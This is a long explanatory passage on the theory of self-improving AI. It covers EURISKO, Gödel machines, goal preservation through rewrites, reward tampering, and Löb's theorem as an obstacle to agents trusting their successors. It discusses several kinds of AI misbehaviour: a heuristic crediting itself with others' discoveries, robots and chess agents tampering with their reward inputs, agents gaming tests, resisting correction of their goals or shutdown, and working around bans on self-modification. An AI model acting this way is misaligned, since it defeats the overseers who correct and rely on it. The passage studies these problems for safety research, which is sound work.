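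Yampolskiy illustrated diminishing returns with an optimizing compiler applied to its own source code. In his hypothetical figures, the first pass makes the compiler 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. In terms of Yudkowsky's series, each gain is about 0.15 times the one before, so an initial 20% gain leads to a total of only about 24%. The compiler runs faster after each pass, but it applies the same optimizations and soon has nothing left to apply them to. Yampolskiy also cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued by induction that slightly better successors would eventually lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design the next AI. The compiler does not meet that condition, and neither Chalmers's argument nor Yudkowsky's theory establishes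 that a seed AI would.

Judging the changes also takes work. Yampolskiy pointed out that an improvement in one area may come with a loss in another, so it is hard to tell whether a new version of a general-purpose program is better overall. An AI that could do 100 kinds of task would need to test each new version on all of them, or understand itself well enough to know which ones a change could affect. The second option takes much less work, but a young seed AI cannot yet do it.

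Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s, is the best-known attempt to get past this point. It stored its heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, as units with named slots such as conditions, actions and a numerical worth, so one heuristic could work on another. For example, a heuristic could create a new one by making a condition more general or more specific. EURISKO then raised or lowered the new heuristic's worth according to its results, and used that worth as its acceptance test.

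Lenat supplied the concepts and starting heuristics for each field by hand, reviewed the results and steered the program away from unpromising work. In 1981 he used EURISKO to help him win a national tournament in designing fleets for a war game, and he credited himself with about 60% of the win. The heuristics' worth ratings also needed monitoring, since one new heuristic earned a very high rating by listing itself as a contributor to valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made. The success-story algorithm avoids this failure by preventing the policy from changing its test.

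Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced the difficulty to how the programs represented knowledge. Lenat's earlier program AM had produced mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change often gave another meaningful concept, but small changes to the code of a heuristic mostly gave nonsense. EURISKO's system of slots made useful changes more likely, but people had designed it, and a new field could require a new one. This fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis that EURISKO stalled because it could not program new domains for itself. Lenat concluded that such programs lacked everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

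EURISKO had access to its own heuristics and a numerical score, but these did not give it insight into which changes were worth making. It was one program on the computers of its time, so we can't conclude from it that self-improvement must stall. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy was general intelligence, which nobody had built.

The project to build a seed AI never got far enough to test the theory. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build one. He came to believe that nobody should do so before working out how the AI would keep its goals, and the institute turned to theory. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser, who then headed it, said that part of its research was on agents that build successors. Steunebrink told him that MIRI was also collaborating on an implementation of the proof-based Gödel machine.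 Two years later, Yampolskiy still described recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical and said that no working software was known to exist.

Researchers on another project kept the idea of growing an AI from a small start, and used tests to judge its growth. In Wang and Goertzel's volume, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University argued that people cannot assemble a general intelligence from hand-written modules. He wanted programmers to write "seed" code that would build its own architecture while interacting with a complex environment. He and his colleagues developed a system like this called AERA, which Steunebrink also worked on. Steunebrink expected such systems to need a great deal of human contact, with occasional tests like those children take at school, and corrections where necessary. According to Yampolskiy, Thórisson and his colleague Eric Nivel held that a program has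 to reprogram itself by experiment, because proofs of correctness are intractable.

### Theorem provers since 2025

When Steunebrink wondered how automated theorem provers would cope, the provers relied largely on hand-written search rules. Language models have since become much better at finding proofs, including in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step.

A model trained on mathematics in effect supplies a better P for the f/P(w) estimate, because it tries promising steps first. In the earlier example, raising the probability of each correct instruction from 1/10 to 1/2 cut the search from 32 years to 4 seconds. The Gödel machine could use such a model without losing its guarantee, since the optimality theorem applies to any initial proof searcher and the permitted instructions keep invalid steps out of the proof. An informal proof would not count, however convincing.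 Schmidhuber's design therefore no longer has to depend on a nearly blind search, and an assessment of its practicality that considers only Levin search is out of date.

A Gödel machine needs axioms that are true of the particular computer it runs on and of that computer's surroundings. For the list search, some of these axioms can come from the written specification of the processor's instruction set. From them, a prover could derive that two routines return the same answers and that one takes half as many steps. But if the faster routine is a binary search, the prover also needs an axiom stating that the list will stay in alphabetical order. If a user later appends an entry out of order, the axiom is false and the program can return wrong answers, even though Lean would have accepted every line of the proof.

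A more cautious axiom would give the probability that the list stays in order, but someone would have to estimate it, most likely by observing what users do. The success-story algorithm uses the same kind of evidence, and a better prover does not add to it. In the earlier example of unreliable hardware, the list search rewrite had to be more than 91% likely to be sound when the job was 40% complete. If the axioms have only a 90% chance of being true, even a flawless proof falls short of that threshold.

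The axioms also have to include the goal. A goal like "the job is done after n steps" is easy to write as a formula. For an assistant that works for people, someone would have to formalize which answers are useful and how much a late answer is worth compared with a wrong one. A model can draft such axioms and, under further assumptions, prove them consistent, but no proof from the axioms can establish that they describe what people want.

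To prove a target theorem, the machine has to reason about what its searcher will find, which is hard when the searcher is a large model. Bias-optimal search is simple enough to reason about because its text fits on a page and each technique's share of the time is known. A language model is a calculation with billions of learned numbers. The axioms could list them all, but nobody knows how to prove much about which theorems such a model will find next year. This may not matter for the faster list search, because the searcher stays the same and its future discoveries may cancel out of the comparison. If the rewrite changes the searcher itself, the machine can't assume that they cancel. The new provers are therefore likely to help most with ordinary speedups and least with rewrites that would make the machine better at improving itself.

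## Keeping goals unchanged through rewrites

Better theorem provers would let a Gödel machine justify more rewrites, but it would still judge each one by its utility function. That function is part of the machine's own code, so a rewrite could replace it. A seed AI has a similar problem because its goals are part of the design it is supposed to understand and improve. Goal preservation means that a system still pursues its original goals after rewriting itself.

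### What the proof protects

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change both its utility function and its target theorem, provided that the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. Schmidhuber argued that the machine could not switch to a "bogus" utility function, one with unfounded promises of big rewards in the near future, because it would first have to prove the rewrite useful by its present function.

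The job with the slow list search shows why. The machine earns 1 divided by the number of steps the job takes, so finishing at step 2 × 10⁹ earns 5 × 10^(−10). Suppose a candidate rewrite installs a new utility function that awards a million units for doing nothing, after which the machine abandons the job. Both sides of the target theorem use the present function, under which the million units don't count and an unfinished job earns 0. To justify the rewrite, the machine would have to prove that 0 is greater than 5 × 10^(−10), which it cannot do if its axioms are true. Like every proof the machine makes, this protection depends on consistent axioms and reliable hardware.

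The test allows some changes of goal. Suppose the machine's utility formula takes 1,000 steps to evaluate and an equivalent one takes 10. Switching saves time and leaves the goal unchanged. The machine might also prove that a rougher formula, wrong in one case in a million, would gain more utility by saving time than it would lose through errors. After the switch, the machine would use the rougher formula to judge all later rewrites, including any that exploit its errors. The proof has to account for those losses in advance because the machine will no longer use the original formula to make decisions.

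### Rewards that arrive as inputs

The machine protects its utility function as the programmers wrote it, mistakes included. Suppose they forgot to require correct answers and based the reward on the program's report that the job is done. A rewrite that sends the report immediately would pass the test. If the programmers then tried to add the missing requirement, the change would reduce utility under the present function, so a rewrite that blocked it could pass as well.

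Schmidhuber's standard utility function has a more general weakness, because it adds up reward inputs. In his example axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two input bits read 11. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot intend 11 to mean that a parcel has arrived, and each delivery takes 1,000 steps. Delivering parcels then earns the robot 3 units per 1,000 steps. If it can instead bridge two wires so that the sensor reads 11 at every step, it collects 3,000 units in the same time.

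The hardware prevents the machine's programs from overwriting the inputs directly. But the machine's outputs move the robot's arm, which may be able to reach the sensor. If the axioms describe the wiring well enough, the machine can prove that it should bridge the wires. The deliveries then stop, although the utility function has not changed.

In an extreme case described by Schmidhuber, the machine deletes most of its software and repeats one rewarding action forever. He expected this only in "certain uninteresting environments", but a machine that controls its own reward input can turn almost any environment into one of them. Once the delivery robot has fixed its sensor at 11, it may have little further use for proofs. If it deletes its proof searcher and someone later repairs the sensor, it will have no means of finding its way back to useful work.

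Designers can avoid this by defining utility over the state of the world. Schmidhuber's function u(s, Env) already takes the state of the environment as an argument, so it could count parcels on a shelf instead of input bits, and bridging the wires would no longer increase utility. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction between agents that only maximize reward, which may hijack their own reward function, and agents whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. This approach is harder to design because the machine sees the shelf only through its inputs, so it needs axioms relating the two, and someone has to define a delivery formally. A careless definition might count empty boxes. Coding agents exploit similar gaps when they raise their test scores without doing the task.

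### The goal design in "Creating Friendly AI"

In 2001, Yudkowsky designed benevolent, or "Friendly", goals for an AI on the assumption that its programmers would make mistakes. He ruled out safeguards that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because the AI would outgrow them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain such an AI, which would leave its own goals as the main protection.

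"Creating Friendly AI" describes a design in which subgoals take their value from higher goals. In one example, two factions on a planet, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so their dispute is about a fact. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would value directing cars to the right only as a way to reduce accidents. If it learned that driving on the right causes 100 accidents a year and driving on the left causes 80, it would switch sides without changing its higher goal.

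The AI is also meant to treat self-improvement as a subgoal, wanting to think better because a more capable AI could do more good. A rewrite that doubled its speed but made it indifferent to people would defeat that purpose. In *The Plan to Singularity*, by contrast, the AI was to judge designs by how well they served "better thinking", and such a rewrite might satisfy that goal.

Decision theory routinely derives the value of means from the value of ends, and programs can do the same. Making sure that a learning system always does so is harder. Recalculating the value of every subgoal from the final goals would be slow, so a practical program would store some of the results, and a stored value can remain after the reason for it is gone. Yudkowsky's list of possible failures includes "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the higher goal it was supposed to serve.

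He also wanted the AI to treat its highest goals as uncertain approximations. What the programmers write down is evidence about the goal they have in mind, and the AI can correct its version as it learns more. Suppose the traffic AI thinks there is an 80% probability that the programmers want the fewest accidents and a 20% probability that they want the fewest deaths. A programmer then tells it to count deaths. If programmers are nine times as likely to say this when they want the fewest deaths, the probability of that goal rises to about 69%. An AI with a fixed goal of preventing accidents would have no reason to change its goal after the same remark, and would count being reprogrammed as a loss.

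Uncertainty about its goals gives the AI a reason to accept correction, but only if it has the right idea of what those goals approximate. If it takes the programmers' words as the standard, it will follow their mistakes. If it tries to work out what they meant, its method may be wrong and need correcting too. Uncertainty therefore makes individual mistakes easier to repair, but the approach still depends on some part of the design being right.

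The agent may also interfere with the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that an agent learning new values already has some, which affect how likely it is to manipulate the learning. Suppose the traffic AI expects to achieve 10 units if the programmers settle on accidents and 100 if they settle on deaths. If it scores itself by whichever goal they choose, it gains by asking leading questions. Armstrong found the problem fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warned that this solution may be too restrictive for agents in general.

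"Creating Friendly AI" describes a much higher standard, which it presents as an ideal before any trade-offs. A perfect Friendly AI would act well even if one programmer had the wrong idea of friendly action, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them did. To do this, the AI needs criteria beyond the programmers' opinions. Yudkowsky pointed to those that people use to choose between moralities as they grow up, such as consistency and lack of obvious bias, though a harmful goal can also be consistent.

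He considered the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the whole Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He replied that everyone who hears the story recognizes the outcome as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood how people make such judgements might need no compromises in its design. But an AI whose only goal was to solve the problem could predict people's horror perfectly and carry on, so the design must also connect that understanding to the AI's goals.

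Yudkowsky meant the AI to want to stay Friendly when it changed itself. An AI that values people's welfare can predict that a version without this value would do less for them, so by its present goals it should reject the change. The argument resembles Schmidhuber's answer about bogus functions, but relies on the AI's own understanding instead of a proof. It supports the claim that a Friendly AI would have a motive to stay Friendly. Yudkowsky also hoped that the AI would correctly foresee how each rewrite would affect its goals, but he had no working seed AI on which to test this.

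### Judging changes by present goals

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) extended the argument to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He used "drives" for tendencies that will be present in such systems unless designers explicitly counteract them, and goal preservation is one of these. A system with a goal takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best. Changing its own software is also an action, and it affects everything the system does afterwards. A new version with a different goal would work towards that goal instead, which would usually serve the present goal less well, so the system has a reason to avoid the change.

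Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, illustrates this with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would then act against everything it had valued before. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving system should first make its goals explicit, because its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, where a later rewrite could change them by accident. This danger is greater for a seed AI than for a Gödel machine, which starts with its utility function written as a formula.

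Yudkowsky thought that attempts to forbid self-modification would fail. If the designers denied a system access to its machine code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build another agent to do the work, or add a layer of software that it could change freely. These examples support his decision not to rely on constraints, but they assume a system capable of finding such workarounds.

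Omohundro gave three exceptions to goal preservation:

- **Goals about the goal itself:** a system might value the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. The best way to serve this goal is to overwrite the function.
- **Storage costs:** if the function takes up a lot of memory, the system may delete parts that it never expects to need.
- **Commitments:** a system may deter an attacker by giving itself a taste for retaliation and letting the attacker see it. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

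Suppose the system would lose 100 units of utility in an attack and another 20 by retaliating, and the chance of an attack is 50%. Without retaliation, the expected loss is 50 units. If a visible commitment to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack to 10%, the expected loss falls to 12. A Gödel machine could prove that it should adopt a new utility function that commits it to retaliate. If the attack happened anyway, it would lose another 20 units by retaliating, which its original function would have rejected. Omohundro called these cases odd, but commitments may not be rare among systems that can inspect one another's code.

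His argument applies to a system only to the extent that it chooses changes by their effect on its goals. EURISKO did not choose changes this way, and its self-crediting heuristic rose in the ratings whether or not this helped the program as a whole. Omohundro argued that advanced systems would move towards consistent goals because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. This gives a capable system a reason to remove such inconsistencies, but it doesn't guarantee that a weak system's goals will survive its early rewrites.

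The talk also gives an example of the reward problem, in which a chess robot keeps a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. The robot could preserve this goal perfectly and still never play another game. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal by what the designers want to happen in the world.

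### Three ways to value a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. At every step, the agent in its model chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The model exaggerates the agent's power to change itself so that a safety result will also cover agents less able to modify themselves.

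An agent in the model assigns a value to each choice by the formula

V = E[ U₁ + γU₂ + γ²U₃ + … ]

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are the utilities of the coming steps, each between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they use for future steps and in how they predict their own future actions.

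Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that normal play earns an average of 0.5 per step. After the replacement, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 by the original function. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … equals 10, the values are as follows:

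| Agent | Utility function used for future steps | Policy used to predict its actions | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future (same result) | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that changing the utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal for such an agent. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its deluded rewards, and people may find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes that it will keep playing as before whatever it does to itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function unchanged.

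The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that one optimal policy makes no modifications, which left open whether other optimal policies might make bad ones.

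The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent knows how each self-modification will affect its later behaviour.
- It judges that behaviour by its present utility function.
- It starts with an optimal policy.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications themselves.

Everitt and colleagues described the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", since these agents are defined as maximizing their original utility while correctly predicting their own changes. The result is still useful because it shows what designers have to get right. An agent that doesn't predict its own changes correctly is the ignorant agent, and one that judges by its future utility functions is the hedonistic agent.

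The target theorem has the form of a realistic test because it applies the present utility function to whatever code will run later. But a Gödel machine may start with a poor policy, so the result of Everitt and colleagues does not apply to it directly, and the machine relies on a separate proof for each rewrite. A young seed AI fails the first condition. Where it does not understand its own code, it cannot predict how a rewrite will change its behaviour, and it may damage its goals as the ignorant agent does, even if it has every motive to keep them.

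Meeting the conditions does not solve the reward problem, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function, not to its inputs. The chess agent might leave its function alone and tamper with the chess program so that it always reports a win. Realistic agents also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. They have a reason to stop learning if learning better values would replace their initial function. They may also stop exploring their environment, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run and the agent may not foresee enough benefit from it.

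The drawback for learning matters for Yudkowsky's correctable goals. If the traffic AI's function is only "fewest accidents", an update to "fewest deaths" replaces that function, and a realistic agent resists it. If the function instead refers to whatever the programmers are trying to achieve, the same update improves the AI's beliefs about its goal without changing the goal. The designers have to make the original goal correctable, because they can't count on adding that property later.

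### Assurance across a billion rewrites

Yudkowsky later asked for much more than a motive. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted by 2006 and published in 2008, he answered people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because an AI could rewrite any constraint in its code. He argued that being able to change a goal does not give the AI a reason to change it. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

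An AI that wants to keep its goals might still misjudge how a rewrite will affect them, and the risk accumulates. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goals, the AI would have a 37% chance of keeping them intact through a million rewrites and practically no chance through a billion. For a 99% chance over a billion rewrites, the risk in each would have to be about one in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low, since even 95% confidence would require about 300 billion trial rewrites without an error.

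In the chapter, Yudkowsky looked to the verification of computer chips for a better method. People are good at finding the main steps of a long proof but miss errors in the details. Theorem provers check details reliably, but at the time they could not find the whole proof for a complex chip alone, so engineers guided them through the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine both abilities, inventing large changes to its own code and verifying each step with extreme reliability. He offered this as one way an AI might keep its goals knowably stable, but did not show how to construct the proofs.

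A proof that rewrites preserve a program's goals can remove the separate risk that each rewrite would otherwise add. Because a computer chip is very nearly deterministic, one general proof might cover a billion rewrites inside it. If the proof's assumptions are true, the goals stay the same through all of them. The risk that an assumption is false does not grow with every rewrite in the same way, but a false assumption could affect all the rewrites at once.

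In a December 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky stated explicitly that the AI should never make a change that might alter its values, and that the techniques guaranteeing this should hold up through a billion successive self-modifications. His 2001 design had included layers of mistake detection, which can reduce errors but cannot rule them out. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compared his early plans to building a gun, loading it and firing it at his own head, although he had never had code that was ready to run.

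The new standard brought Yudkowsky closer to Schmidhuber's use of proof, but the two wanted to prove different things. A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite leads to higher expected utility, and this proof depends on axioms about the environment. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that a rewrite leaves the AI's values unchanged. That guarantee could hold even if the AI had mistaken beliefs about the world, although the AI would then pursue the right goal badly. It still requires a system to reason about its successor's reasoning, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this.

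### Keeping a goal and choosing one

A proof that an AI will keep its goal does not show that the goal is a good one. The 2008 chapter distinguishes technical failure from philosophical failure. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its programmers think it does, because they misunderstand their own code. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it was the wrong thing to build. Goal preservation prevents neither if the error is already there when the AI starts to rewrite itself.

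Yudkowsky had drawn the distinction more sharply in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which lists ways of wiping out humanity that are easier than building a Friendly AI. One is to rewrite an AI by a process that does not preserve its goal, such as directed evolution. Another is to find a theory that preserves the goal through every rewrite, without understanding how to choose a goal that would have the effects the programmers expect. In his example, people train an AI to make humans smile, and it acquires a utility function that it can satisfy by covering the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Proving that the AI would keep this utility function through every rewrite would not correct the error.

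Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their theorem, writing that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". They measured an agent's performance by its initial utility function and assumed that this function captures what people want. The philosopher Colin Allen, replying to Yudkowsky in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, picked out a remark that raises the same problem, in which Yudkowsky called building software that does what its programmers mean "a major, nontrivial technical challenge".

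Reliable preservation can make a bad choice of goal worse, because a program that protects a mistaken goal has a reason to stop its programmers from correcting it. A program whose goals drift may also become dangerous, but its programmers may still be able to correct it. In his December 2008 post, Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift. Once it was intelligent enough to guarantee its later rewrites, he thought, whatever values it had by then would be frozen forever. If so, designers have to settle on the right goal, or on a dependable way of correcting it, before the AI becomes good at keeping the goal it has.

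## Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

A program that replaces most of its own code has in effect built a new program. Yampolskiy suggested describing recursive self-improvement as an attempt to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. The old program can't check everything the new one will do, because the new one will meet unforeseen situations and may change itself further. The old program therefore has to approve the way its successor makes decisions. If both decide by formal proof, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this approval.

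### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and let □φ stand for the statement that T proves φ. Anyone who believes T's axioms will also accept □φ → φ, which means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem limits when T itself can prove this:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

For example, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T proves the conjecture itself.

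The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves that if φ is false, T does not prove φ.
2. Let T* be T with "φ is false" as an extra axiom. T* proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. T* therefore proves that T* is consistent.
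4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent. Since "φ is false" leads to a contradiction in T, T proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same T. The first agent might reason as follows:

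1. The successor's code shows that it will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

T can prove the first step, which is a fact about a program. The second requires T to prove □(a is safe) → (a is safe) for every action a available to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it proves that all of those actions are safe, in which case the safety test rejects nothing. Otherwise the agent can't complete the argument and has no grounds for handing control to the successor.

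Suppose ten of a delivery robot's 1,000 possible actions would injure someone. If T's axioms are true, T does not prove any of the ten safe, so the successor will never take them. But the first agent can't establish this in T. It would have to prove, for each of the ten actions, that T contains no proof that the action is safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that T fails to prove even one statement would show that T is consistent.

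This is a more serious limit than being unable to prove improvements that depend on something like Goldbach's conjecture. Those improvements are unusual, but here the argument fails even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. An agent that could predict each of its successor's actions could prove them safe one at a time, but it would then gain little from having a more capable successor.

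Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made the obstacle a research topic in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called an agent "tiling" if its decision process approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They refined the work at workshops in November 2012, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and in April 2013.

### An untrusted adviser and a proof checker

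*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simple model to show where the missing step falls in a fuller argument. The agent in the model has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", an intelligent component that the designers don't fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action if it supplies a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it uses the fallback. Someone who believes T's axioms can conclude that this agent never does worse than its fallback.

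The agent can choose to rewrite itself. Suppose its fallback is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the suggester proposes a rewrite into an agent of the same kind with a better fallback. There is a 10% chance that something interferes with the new agent before it can act, which would leave a utility of 0.2. Otherwise, the new agent's fallback is worth 0.6. If the new agent always used its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, more than the old agent's 0.5. To justify the rewrite, the old agent then only has to show that the new agent will never do worse than the new agent's fallback.

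The old agent can prove that the new one will either use its fallback or take an action that T proves is at least as good as the fallback. But the old agent must then infer that such an action really is at least as good. If T allowed that inference for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the new fallback provably the worst possible policy.

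They defended the model by arguing that logic suits reasoning about source code, and that a system needing very high confidence in its successor's code would probably use it. They did not expect a real system to reason about the physical world by formal logic alone, but they expected similar difficulties in frameworks that do not use proofs.

### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger system can prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. This suggests giving each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating, for each sentence φ, that if T₀ proves φ then φ is true. T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can complete the argument for a successor that reasons in T₆, which can do the same for one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites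 the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify another in this way.

The agents can't move up the series instead. If T₆ proved that everything T₇ proves is true, every theorem of T₇ would also be a theorem of T₆. One of those theorems is that T₆ is consistent, and a consistent T₆ can't prove that.

Designers who expected a billion rewrites could start a billion levels up, but they would have to fix the number in advance. Every rewrite would use up a level, whether it was a trivial speedup or a new architecture. Each successor would also have weaker mathematics than the agent that built it, although the purpose was to build better agents. An agent whose system contains the whole series could put off choosing its starting level, but any level it chose would allow only a finite number of rewrites.

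Designers can avoid the descent by keeping the verifier fixed, as the success-story algorithm prevents the learner from changing its test. If no rewrite can change or bypass the verifier, a proof about the code can show that every later version will act only on valid proofs in T. Because the designers believe T's axioms, they can conclude that those actions will be safe without the program having to reach that conclusion itself. However, the program then can't speed up its verifier or replace T with better axioms, which the Gödel machine is supposed to be able to do.

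### The procrastination paradox

Simply letting the agent rely on its equals does not work either. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, which leaves the same choice to its next version, running the same code. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or prove that leaving it for later is fine. In both cases the button gets pressed eventually, so the agent does not need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

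An agent that keeps putting off pressing the button wrongly assumes that the next version's proof must be right, when each version's proof relies on the next one's, without end. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot make this assumption, so it finds no justification for waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. They concluded that a good remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

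The paradox also rules out some endless chains of different theories. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reported a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories that all include ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true, then none of them describes the ordinary numbers correctly. They can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. In such a system, "someone presses the button at step n" can be true when n is one of the extra numbers, which no clock will ever reach, even though nobody presses the button at any ordinary step.

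One reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, objected that infinite postponement doesn't seem possible in real life. The argument for waiting leads from each agent to its successor but has no starting point. In a finite universe, the last agent has nobody to leave the button to. Designers could also limit the number of successors. A last step does guarantee that the waiting ends. But even in a finite universe, a consistent T doesn't permit the inference about equal successors. If the designers add that inference as an axiom, T becomes inconsistent, and the agent can then prove that harmful actions are safe as easily as it can prove that waiting is fine.

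### Remedies that use logic

Fallenstein found in 2013 that an infinite series of theories can work if each theory, T_n, proves that only certain kinds of theorem of the next, T_(n+1), are true. These theorems state that something holds at every step, where a computation can check each step. "The AI does not destroy the world up to step n, for every n" is an example. "Someone presses the button at some step" is not, because it claims only that a suitable step exists. All the theories in the series are true of the ordinary natural numbers, and an agent can use them to justify any number of rewrites.

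Fallenstein and Soares applied this to expected utility by making later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most about 0.05 to a total that can be as high as 10. The agent can then compare totals over infinitely many steps through a series of finite checks. For every pair of times, it takes the reward from the proposed action up to the first time, adds the most that could still follow, and compares the sum with the reward from the fallback up to the second time. The proposed action is at least as good overall if the sum is never smaller than the fallback's reward.

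Discounting also gives the agent a reason not to wait. Pressing the button now is worth 1, and pressing it at the next step is worth 0.9. Discounting suits many tasks, but it changes any goal that doesn't depend on when something happens. Fallenstein and Soares only outlined the result for discounted rewards and said a fully satisfying solution remained an open problem.

### Remedies that use probability

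An agent that reasons with probabilities can rely on its successor without assuming the successor is always right. Suppose each of the successor's actions gains 1 unit if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad, and the agent believes that 99.9% of them will be good. The expected gain is about 0.9 units per action, so handing over control is better than doing nothing. Löb's theorem does not block this reasoning, because the agent never claims that everything its successor proves is true.

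The difficulty can come back when the agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues designed a system that does this consistently. Consider the statement "the probability of this statement is below 1/2". If the system gave it a probability below 1/2, the statement would be true, and the system would have to give it probability 1. If the system gave it a probability above 1/2, the statement would be false, and the system would have to give it probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. This doesn't lead to a contradiction because the system has access to its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error, so it can't determine whether this one is slightly below 1/2. Christiano and colleagues meant the system to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares reported that the procrastination paradox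 affects it in almost the same form as it affects systems based on proofs.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and revises them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the long run, an agent that reasons this way comes to rely on its later judgement. Assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. It also becomes nearly certain that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute, without having to prove that they never will.

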